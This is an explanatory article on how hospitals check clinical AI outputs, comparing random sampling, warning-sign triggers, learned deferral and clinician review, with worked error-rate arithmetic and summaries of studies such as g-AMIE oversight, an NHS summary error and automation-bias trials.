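Hospitals do not have enough clinicians to check everything their AI tools produce. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, told a conference panel in April 2026 that hospitals treat the human in the loop as a safeguard, although people are "terrible at vigilance" and "there are not enough humans." Michael Pfeffer, head of information technology at Stanford Health Care, thought checking everything was neither feasible nor always necessary. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, he said physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check each summary and citation. He considered people essential for acting on AI findings, for example by giving fluids to a patient who is getting worse.

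Acting on findings takes clinicians' time as well. Staff at Jefferson Health, also in Philadelphia, built an AI tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological conditions. Luis Taveras, the system's chief information officer, told the panel that the tool was returning useful results but the team was too small to handle them all. Stanford tries to work out its staffing needs before launching a tool. For one that reads heart ultrasounds, for example, it would estimate how many more cardiologists it would need.

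A hospital that can't check every output can have experts review a random sample, or it can use triggers, which are rules that send an output to an expert if it has a warning sign, such as low confidence or an unsupported citation. It can also use learned deferral, in which developers train a model to hand certain cases to a person.

### How many errors remain

A short formula allows a rough comparison of these options:

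remaining errors = N × m × (1 − R × c)

N is the number of outputs, and m is the share of them that are wrong. R is the share of wrong outputs that reach an expert, and the catch rate, c, is the share of those that the expert corrects.

Suppose the dosing tool gives 10,000 answers in a month and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. The pharmacists have time to review 1,000 answers, which takes about 67 hours at four minutes each, and they correct 60% of the errors they see. These figures are invented, but a hospital could replace them with its own.

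- With random sampling, the pharmacists see a tenth of the errors, so R is 0.1. They see 20 errors and correct 12, and 188 remain.
- With a trigger that puts 70% of the errors among the 1,000 reviewed answers, they see 140 errors and correct 84, and 116 remain.
- With full review, they see all 200 errors and correct 120, and 80 remain. This would take 667 hours.

The trigger catches seven times as many errors as random sampling for the same amount of work. More careful pharmacists couldn't match that under random sampling, because they would need to catch more than 100% of the errors in the outputs they review.

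The hospital might instead tell its pharmacists to spread their 67 hours over all 10,000 answers, which would give them 24 seconds for each, hardly enough time to open a patient's kidney results. This would catch more errors than random sampling if their catch rate stayed above 6%, but more than the trigger only if it stayed above 42%.

A hospital needs random sampling to estimate how many errors there are, even though it is a poor way to catch them. Triggers are designed to select answers that are worse than average, so the error rate among those answers is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. Even a random sample underestimates the error rate if reviewers miss errors. The pharmacists in the example would find 12 errors in 1,000 answers and might report an error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%.

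Measuring R is harder still, because the hospital has to look for errors among the answers that the trigger did not select. In the example, those 9,000 answers contain 60 errors, or one in 150. If the pharmacists spent 150 of their monthly reviews on these answers, they would see about one error a month and might not recognize it. A hospital would therefore need a long time to check a vendor's claim that its trigger has an R of 70%.

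### Reviewers who change correct answers

The formula assumes that reviewers never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But a pharmacist may misread a chart or distrust an unusual dose that was right for the patient. If f is the share of the correct answers she reviews that she wrongly changes, the number of remaining errors rises by f × the number of correct answers reviewed. The table shows the result if f is 2%.

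| Method | Answers reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 208 |
| Trigger | 1,000 | 84 | 17 | 133 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 120 | 196 | 276 |

Full review now has the worst result, and even random sampling does slightly more harm than good. The pharmacists are no less competent than before, but 98% of the answers they read in a full review are correct, which gives them far more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

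share of wrong answers among those reviewed > f ÷ (c + f)

With f at 2% and c at 60%, the threshold is 3.2%. Of the answers the trigger selects, 14% are wrong, which is well above that threshold. Reviewing these answers would remain worthwhile until the pharmacists spoiled nearly one in ten of the correct ones. With full review, the limit would be about one in eighty.

Some errors do more harm than others, and a simple count ignores this. If a pharmacist wrongly questions a dose, the doctor may only have to make a phone call, while a missed overdose of enoxaparin can kill. A hospital that weighted errors by harm might still prefer full review for a few dangerous drugs. But it would have to measure f as well as c, and a safety report that lists only the errors reviewers corrected leaves out the ones they introduced.

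### Which warning signs to use

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that reviewers check outputs that have particular warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. Some of the signs they list concern the model's behavior: hallucinations, unsupported citations, agreement with an unsafe premise in the question, and answers that change between runs of the same question. Others concern whether the case is rare, atypical or urgent.

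Unsupported citations are among the easier errors for software to detect, because it can compare each claim in an answer with the passage cited for it. A reviewer can also confirm them quickly, so both R and c should be high for this kind of error. This check would not flag an answer that left out kidney disease, and a hurried pharmacist might not notice the omission either. Errors that are hard for software to flag may therefore be hard for people to catch too. If so, a catch rate measured on flagged answers would overstate how often people catch errors in the rest.

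Asking a model the same question several times reveals errors it makes only some of the time, but a model that has learned something wrong may repeat it every time. Unlike the other triggers, high acuity (the patient is seriously ill or could deteriorate quickly) doesn't by itself suggest that the output is wrong. If the tool is wrong about intensive-care patients no more often than about other patients, sending their cases to an expert catches no more errors than sending a random sample of the same size. Reviewing them can still be the best use of the expert's time, since an error is more likely to kill these patients.

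An LLM judge can also act as a trigger. The best one in the German hospital audit found about 90% of the serious errors, compared with 70% in the example. If a judge that good also flagged a tenth of the correct answers, the pharmacists would receive 180 wrong answers and 980 correct ones, or 1,160 in all, but they have time for only 1,000. The hospital would then have to rank the flagged answers or raise the flagging threshold, and either would probably lower R.

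None of this shows how well triggers work in a hospital. Amoei and colleagues say the natural next study would compare their targeted review with uniform review, or with review triggered by accuracy alone.

### Teaching a model to hand over cases

Low model confidence is a reason to call an expert, but it doesn't show that the expert would do better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a scan and the available radiologist has a 50% chance, handing over the scan makes an error more likely.

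*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) builds this comparison into training. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it. The training data includes a sample of the expert's own decisions, so the system can learn which kinds of case she tends to get right. During training, each case is scored by whether the chosen one, classifier or expert, gets it right. The ideal rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

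This objective is hard to optimize directly because a small change in the model usually changes no decisions, so the training process can't tell which changes would help. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smoother substitute that developers can add to ordinary training methods and that, with enough data, leads to the same ideal rule.

Engadget's *MIT AI system knows when to make a medical diagnosis or defer* reported that the model and expert together did 8% better at recognizing an enlarged heart on chest X-rays than either did alone. The system could also adjust how often it deferred based on the expert's experience and availability. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues presented CoDoC, which uses a predictive AI tool's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the tool or defer to a clinician.

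Later experiments produced very different savings. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, from 2022, tested three methods of finding patients with additional illnesses from their medical records. It measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. The model scored 0.70 without any handovers. To reach 0.82, ordinary learned deferral had to hand over 54% of patients, and a version that also used the model's uncertainty had to hand over 49%. Simply handing over the patients the model was least certain about helped only slightly. This favors learned deferral, but a hospital with time to review a tenth of its cases could not use a system that hands over half of them.

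A system for judging liver scarring from CT scans needed much less help from experts. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that it reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%, leaving about 8% to 26% of cases for a radiologist. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.92 on data from the same source as its training data and 0.86 to 0.87 on outside data. The model was better at recognizing early scarring, and the radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Routing cases between a model and a clinician helps much less when both are good at the same cases.

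Most hospitals have many experts, which complicates both training and use. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training cases and wants the system to choose among 20 pharmacists. If every pharmacist judged every case, they would make 200,000 judgments, which would take more than 13,000 hours at four minutes each. If only one pharmacist judged each case, the developer would have 5% of those judgments and would have to estimate the rest. *Probabilistic learning to defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) addresses both missing judgments and the distribution of work.

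A system that aims only for accuracy would send nearly every hard case to the best pharmacist, who would soon have too little time for any of them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how much work each expert receives and treats some errors as more serious than others. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) limits coverage, the share of cases that the AI handles alone. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) examines how adding experts can cause underfitting, in which a model fails to learn even the patterns in its own training data. *DeferredSeg* (2026) extends deferral to experts to a new task, segmentation, which means marking the outline of an organ or tumor on a scan.

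Learned deferral would be hard to use for something like the dosing tool, for two reasons. First, these systems learn from cases with a definite correct answer, such as whether a heart is enlarged, whereas a written answer about enoxaparin can be right about the dose and wrong about the monitoring. Second, nobody reviews the cases the system keeps, so the software decides which patients have an expert in the loop. California's law on insurance denials would not allow this, since a licensed professional has to make every denial on medical grounds. For other uses, a hospital would want to check regularly that the system still keeps the right cases, because the pharmacists whose decisions it learned from will improve, tire or leave.

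### When the clinician and the model fail together

Sending a case to an expert helps only if she gets it right. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure, before adopting a model, whether it fails on the same cases as their clinicians. Two models can both be 90% accurate even though one fails on exactly the cases the clinicians miss and the other is right on the cases they miss.

There are reasons to expect clinicians and models to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million tests of each version, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because some inputs were harder than others. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A language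 model trained on text written by doctors may also have picked up their habits of thought. But models don't get tired as doctors do, and a comparison on 2,133 written cases found that people's errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from one another. Based on that result, a clinician is likely to add more as a second check than another model would.

Their proposed audit starts with clinicians who write down a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators give the model the same information and score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. They then put each case into one of four cells. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 1,000 cases:

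| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

The model could correct the clinician's mistake in 8.0% of cases, but in another 6.0% she might replace her right answer with the model's wrong one. Both are wrong in the remaining 1.5%, which is the double-fault rate. If their errors were independent, that rate would be 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%. The observed rate is 2.1 times that, so the hospital can't treat the clinician and the model as independent checks on each other.

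The double-fault rate also limits what routing can achieve, because a system that always chose whichever of the two was right would still leave 1.5% of cases wrong. It also limits the catch rate. The model is wrong in 7.5% of cases, and in a fifth of those the clinician would have been wrong on her own. A reviewer who relied entirely on her own knowledge would therefore recognize at most about 80% of the model's errors, however much time she had, compared with about 90% if the errors were independent. She might do better if she could see the sources, or if she and the model were wrong in different ways and the disagreement made her look again.

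An overlap measured while the clinician and the model work separately may not last once they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A model that copies the clinician's answer can't correct it, so the audit hides each one's answer from the other. For the same reason, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who are using the tool.

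### How many cases an audit needs

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if, for example, its double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. In their example, the limit would be about 0.86%. If the confidence interval for the measured rate includes the limit, the audit is too small to determine whether the model exceeds it, and the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict how it uses the tool. They also want a stricter limit for cases in which an error could do serious harm.

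This requires a very large audit. The clinician and model would both be wrong in about seven of 1,000 cases if their errors were independent. The hospital could be confident of being below the limit only if it found two or fewer such cases, so an acceptable model would rarely pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that it would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. By the same arithmetic, an audit would need roughly 40,000 cases to give it a 90% chance of passing. Serious harm is also rare. If it occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would contain only about ten examples. Amoei and colleagues call this a minimum for detecting such events, not a precise estimate.

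At ten minutes a case, experts would need more than 3,300 hours to decide the correct answers for 20,000 cases, not counting the time of the clinicians who have to answer them first. Several hospitals could share the work, but the result would then be less informative about any one of them, since Amoei and colleagues regard overlap as local and dependent on the task, the patients and the model version. They also call for a new audit after any material version change, and admit that this will be hardest where vendors update often.

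The audit is a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual. To their knowledge, nobody has published the four cells for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The double-fault rate of 1.5% therefore does not measure any real tool.

Their plan for daily use also needs many clinicians. In every case, a clinician would record a judgment before seeing the model's, and an independent second clinician would settle any disagreement. In their example, the clinician is right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 14% of cases, so at least 1,400 of 10,000 cases would go to a second clinician. A hospital might accept this for difficult diagnoses, where a doctor has to form her own view anyway. It makes less sense for the dosing tool, since a doctor who asks it how much enoxaparin to give often has no answer of her own to record first.

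## Review of an output before it reaches the patient

In some clinical AI systems, the AI writes a draft that nobody may act on until a designated reviewer releases it. Because the reviewer sees every output, the number of errors that reach patients depends on how many she corrects and how many she introduces.

### One draft, from queue to patient

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an approval page for reports that tell patients with long-term illnesses how well they are keeping to their treatment. For example, for a patient with high blood pressure who sent in home readings but skipped several days, the software collects his medication list, readings and a short dialogue with him, and a language model drafts the report. For each topic, the draft covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next.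 It must state any gaps in the data, such as the skipped days, instead of guessing.

The case enters the physician's queue labeled urgent, attention or stable. The model proposes the label, but a fixed rule can override it. Skipped blood pressure checks make this case urgent, no matter how good the other readings look.

The physician then opens a single page that shows each passage beside the chart it describes. For example, she can check a statement that the patient's blood pressure has fallen against the curve next to it. She edits the text in place, ticks a box to confirm the medications, picks a follow-up interval from a menu and clicks a button to approve and export the report. The model cannot send anything itself, so a draft is not sent unless she approves it.

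A useful log of this process would keep the model's draft, the version the physician approved, the time of each, and her reasons for any changes. A hospital could then compare the two versions and count the errors she corrected and the ones she introduced. Zhang and colleagues chose not to have the system learn from edits, so a physician who keeps making the same correction has to tell the developers herself.

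### The wrong version saved

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reviewed his medical records, which included a summary by Annie, an Anima Health AI tool that helps general practices process incoming documents.

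The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary described chest pain and shortness of breath, likely from angina, and did not mention tonsillitis. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medications with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City."

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), called the case a one-off human error. He said that a medical summariser, who prepares such summaries for the practice, had spotted the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version." Noble also said that a person has to review every document before the practice files it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

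The summariser had already done the hard part by noticing that the text was wrong, but the correction never reached the record. The case therefore counts as a miss in the catch rate, although a practice that measured only how often its staff notice errors would count it as a success.

Software can guard against this kind of slip. It could keep an AI draft out of the patient's record until someone approves a particular version, and warn users before they discard their own edits. It could also check the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals, which would have caught "Health Hospital" before anyone read the summary. Nolan does not describe Annie's screens, so it is unclear whether the summariser ignored a warning or never got one.

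Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk products. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this category before it enters a patient's record. Noble did not say whether the summariser was a clinician.

The error was discovered because a nurse asked the man about his diabetes at a routine blood test. TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that a watchdog wants patients to be given their notes to check when a doctor uses an AI scribe, a tool that writes up consultations. A patient can easily recognize an illness he has never had but is less likely to notice a wrong dose, and the NHS worker warned that many elderly or less literate patients might not spot a problem.

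### Faulty replies that doctors sent

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) measured how often reviewers miss errors in AI drafts. In a simulation, primary care physicians used AI drafts to answer messages from a patient portal, a website where patients write to their doctors. The researchers had planted factual errors or harmful omissions in some of the drafts.

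The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors, and that some drafts went out unedited. Medical Economics reports that most of the physicians missed serious mistakes.

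The catch rate in this simulation was therefore about a third. If the pharmacists in the dosing example did no better, reviewing all 10,000 answers would still leave about 133 of the 200 errors, compared with 80 at the assumed catch rate of 60%. But the simulated replies could not hurt anyone, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual.

Clinicians in real clinics seem more hesitant to use such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots among them, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. This is consistent with the simulation, because an edited draft can still contain its original error. AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing may have been trimming. A doctor who ignores a draft and writes her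 own reply avoids the draft's errors but loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

That time may be very short. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. Opening the patient's chart to verify one dose could easily take longer. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

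### An AI that takes the history but gives no advice

In the portal pilots, the doctor reviewed a reply to a message she could read in seconds. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested oversight of a whole consultation. They adapted Google's AMIE into g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), which interviews patients by text but may not give them individualized medical advice, including diagnoses and recommendations for tests or treatment. A physician reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient.

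The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview. They contrast it with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Alan therefore needs enough doctors on duty to keep up with the conversations, while g-AMIE's finished cases can wait in a queue.

Three AI agents do the work before the physician sees the case:

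- The dialogue agent takes the patient's history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. At the end, it summarizes what the patient said and invites corrections.
- The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If it detects medical advice, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts.
- The note agent writes up the case in the SOAP format that doctors commonly use: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (likely diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

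The physician uses an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed after interviewing 10 outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, the SOAP note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. She then either authorizes the message, with its diagnosis and next steps, or asks the patient to come in for a follow-up consultation.

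To test the system, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two control groups, with 20 clinicians each, had to follow the same ban on advice and write the same documents as g-AMIE.

Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. They did not know whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Nineteen other physicians then graded the results.

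| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct (automated grading) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

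g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, and the actors preferred talking to it. Overseeing it also took about 40% less of a physician's time than conducting a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the overseers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did.

### Whether the overseers helped

The last row of the table matters most for judging the review itself. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues found that the edits did not significantly improve, in the statistical sense, the appropriateness of the diagnoses or the management plans. The overseers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's patient messages, but the graders thought the overseers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

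Like the pharmacists in the dosing example, the overseers may have had more good drafts that they could make worse than bad ones that they could improve. They may also have disagreed with the graders about what a note is for, since some overseers edited with billing in mind or to make the text clearer for patients. And the overseers had no training in the task.

The overseers did better with confabulations, the researchers' term for details in the note that don't match the interview. These occurred in 12.5% of g-AMIE's cases, and a qualitative review found that the overseers consistently corrected them. Editing also improved the advice about follow-up. The overseers may have corrected confabulations more reliably than wrong diagnoses because they could check a symptom against the transcript but had no record of the right diagnosis to check against.

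The study cannot show that such oversight would protect real patients. The actors worked from scripts with known answers, and everyone communicated by text. The control groups did an unfamiliar job without training, so their scores do not show how they would perform in an ordinary clinic. The researchers did not plant errors, so they could not measure how often overseers catch them. Some overseers said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care than the cockpit allowed. Google researchers ran the study, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it.

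### Lesions the AI missed

Reviewers can also find problems that the AI never mentioned, if someone asks them to look. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eastern Taiwan in the second half of 2025. Trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. An AI system marked lesions green, yellow or red, where red meant that the lesion looked high-risk and the person needed to see a specialist.

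Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable images. They could see the AI's colors, but they had instructions to search every image for lesions the AI had overlooked. Of the 68 lesions marked red, they confirmed 12 as high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and had not detected the other two.

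If the specialists had reviewed only the red lesions, they would have missed these four, a quarter of the 16 they found. Reviewing the yellow ones too would have meant checking 345 more lesions to find one of the four. Finding the other three required reading images that the AI had classified as harmless or empty. Across the whole screening, the specialists read about 1,070 images for each additional high-risk lesion, and three specialists read every image.

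The specialists may still have missed some lesions. The study used their consensus as the correct answer and did not biopsy every lesion, so any lesion that both the AI and the specialists overlooked does not appear in the results. Seeing the AI's colors first may also have made the specialists more likely to agree with it. The estimate of 75% for the AI's sensitivity could therefore be too high, and it is imprecise because there were only 16 high-risk lesions (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 89.8%).

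Some of the missed lesions were near the edge of the photograph, only partly visible, or similar in color to the tissue around them, which suggests that reviewers should look hardest for lesions like these. Software could flag such images for a closer look even when the AI finds nothing in them.

### What happens after a correction

When an AI system drafts a message to a patient, a reviewer can fix an error by editing the message before it goes out. Other AI systems follow a patient for days and make new recommendations as test results arrive, so a correction also has to influence what the system does next.

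Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* by replaying 300 cases to AI systems one stage at a time. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. The researchers found the first serious error in each run and restarted the system from that point with different feedback. In one version, they told it only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it a structured correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

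People with clinical backgrounds then rated the outcomes of 150 such errors for potential harm, meaning harm that a decision could foreseeably cause if someone followed it. The raters did not know which feedback the system had received.

| Outcome | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| System fixed the original error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error fixed, and the new decision was defensible and posed no serious risk | 15.0% | 56.0% |
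| New, unrelated potential harm within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A rejection without reasons usually failed because it gave the system no information about what was wrong. The same clinical content worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured form (72.6%), so a doctor could just write two or three sentences.

Structured corrections were clearly better at fixing errors, but new problems followed them more often, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues found few corrections that were risky in themselves, and suspect that the systems kept following corrections after the patient's condition had changed. For example, a doctor might tell a system to lower the dose of enoxaparin because a patient's kidneys are failing. If the kidneys recover two days later but the system keeps the lower dose, the patient may get too little to prevent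 a clot.

The evidence for this explanation is modest. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up only 21% of the new problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections. The cases were also replays, so a patient's later results could not change in response to the system's recommendations. In a pilot, ten clinicians who rated the same 50 errors agreed little on whether a decision was potentially harmful (0.16 on a version of kappa).

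A hospital should require reviewers to give a reason and a corrected action with each rejection. It should also show them their earlier corrections when new results arrive, because they would miss new errors if they checked only whether the flagged one was gone.

### Making errors visible

An approval screen works best if it shows the reviewer where errors are likely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 summaries of the notes from 100 emergency visits. Physicians found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. Most errors had little potential for harm, but one summary omitted that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a suspected stroke.

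Hallucinations were most common in the plan and in a section for other events, and included specialist appointments that nobody had arranged. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, followed by the history of the patient's complaint. GPT-4 is now an old model, and some of its hallucinations filled gaps left when the researchers removed identifying details. Current tools may make fewer errors or make them in other sections, so a hospital would need to repeat the analysis with its own tool.

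Reviewers need a different screen for each of the two kinds of error. A reviewer can check a suspicious appointment in the summary by looking for the matching line in the original note, but to find an omission she has to read the whole note. The notes in this study had a median length of about 800 words, which takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Software could shorten the reading time by highlighting findings in the note that are missing from the summary.

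| Error | What the screen could show | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | The source passage beside each statement | The reviewer still has to read it |
| Omission | Findings in the source that the draft leaves out | Cannot show what nobody recorded |
| Missing measurement | A marked gap and an urgent label | Covers only measurements the designers expected |
| Wrong version saved | The edits about to be lost, before filing | Frequent warnings become easy to dismiss |
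| Outdated correction | The correction's date and all results since then | The reviewer has to judge whether it still applies |

Overseers of g-AMIE spent some of their effort shortening its notes, for instance by deleting its explanation of the possible diagnoses. That explanation might have helped them judge the diagnosis, but patients and later doctors may not need it. The review screen could show the explanation to overseers and leave it out of the final note.

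There is little evidence on how much any of these features raises the catch rate. In the pilot by Zhang and colleagues, three physicians reviewed 24 reports on the page with charts beside the text. They rated the drafts about as good as their own reports, changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problems. But the researchers had planted no errors, so it is unclear whether the drafts had no serious problems or the physicians missed them. The researchers also did not compare their page with a plainer one.

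The physicians also reported no significant time savings, although the drafts needed few changes. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the physicians remained responsible for each report and so felt they had to check all of it. The researchers suggest that future tools should let physicians check selectively, for example by focusing on passages where the model has low confidence. Selective checking would save time but, as with any trigger, would miss errors in the passages that were not selected.

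## Clinicians who check AI advice while using it

In the most common arrangement, the only person who checks an AI tool's answer is the clinician who asked for it. For example, a junior doctor on a night shift might ask a dosing tool how much enoxaparin to give, read the answer and write the prescription.

A doctor who asks an AI for advice while treating a patient has some advantages over a pharmacist working through an approval queue. She has met the patient, she sees the answer before anyone acts on it, and she can ignore it without permission. But unlike the pharmacist, whose job is to look for errors, she has to treat the patient, and each minute of checking delays the treatment. She also reads the AI's answer while she is still working out her own. And she presumably asked because she was unsure, so her questions may be about the things on which she is least able to recognize a wrong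 answer.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

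Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right. These scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, flawed advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three.

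The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, so lack of knowledge alone should not explain the result. But no group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no tool.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually set its recommendations by hand. Nine were correct for the first ten recordings, six for the second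 ten, five for the third ten and none for the last ten.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. Unaided accuracy, which the researchers measured in half of the participants, stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, participants did worse with the advice than without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked them directly about changes in the system.

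The participants also lowered accuracy when the AI was working well. It was right on 90% of the first block, and they would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

Some of their deference was reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a participant gets 80% of heart sounds right and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If their errors are independent, she expects to disagree with it on about 22% of recordings and to be wrong in six out of seven of those disagreements, so changing her answer seems the better choice each time. The only sign of a malfunction is how often she disagrees, which rises to 80% of recordings when the AI is always wrong. Software could track this rate, which someone concentrating on one heart sound at a time is unlikely to do.

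The experiment took place in a laboratory. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, so they cannot say how much of the final result came from the mismatch and how much from the AI's errors.

### A catch rate of one third

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied advice that was mostly right. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each response, CORA, a grounded tool the researchers had built, showed them its own answer with cited sources, and they could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

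The published counts allow a reconstruction of all 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician's first answer wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases. Physicians had first answered correctly in 48 of these, and they kept the correct answer in 31 of those 48. In the other 44 cases they had also been wrong at first, and none of them ended with a correct answer. Physicians therefore caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%, about the same rate as in the simulation where doctors sent AI-drafted replies to patients. If they had kept every correct first answer, they would still have caught only 52%.

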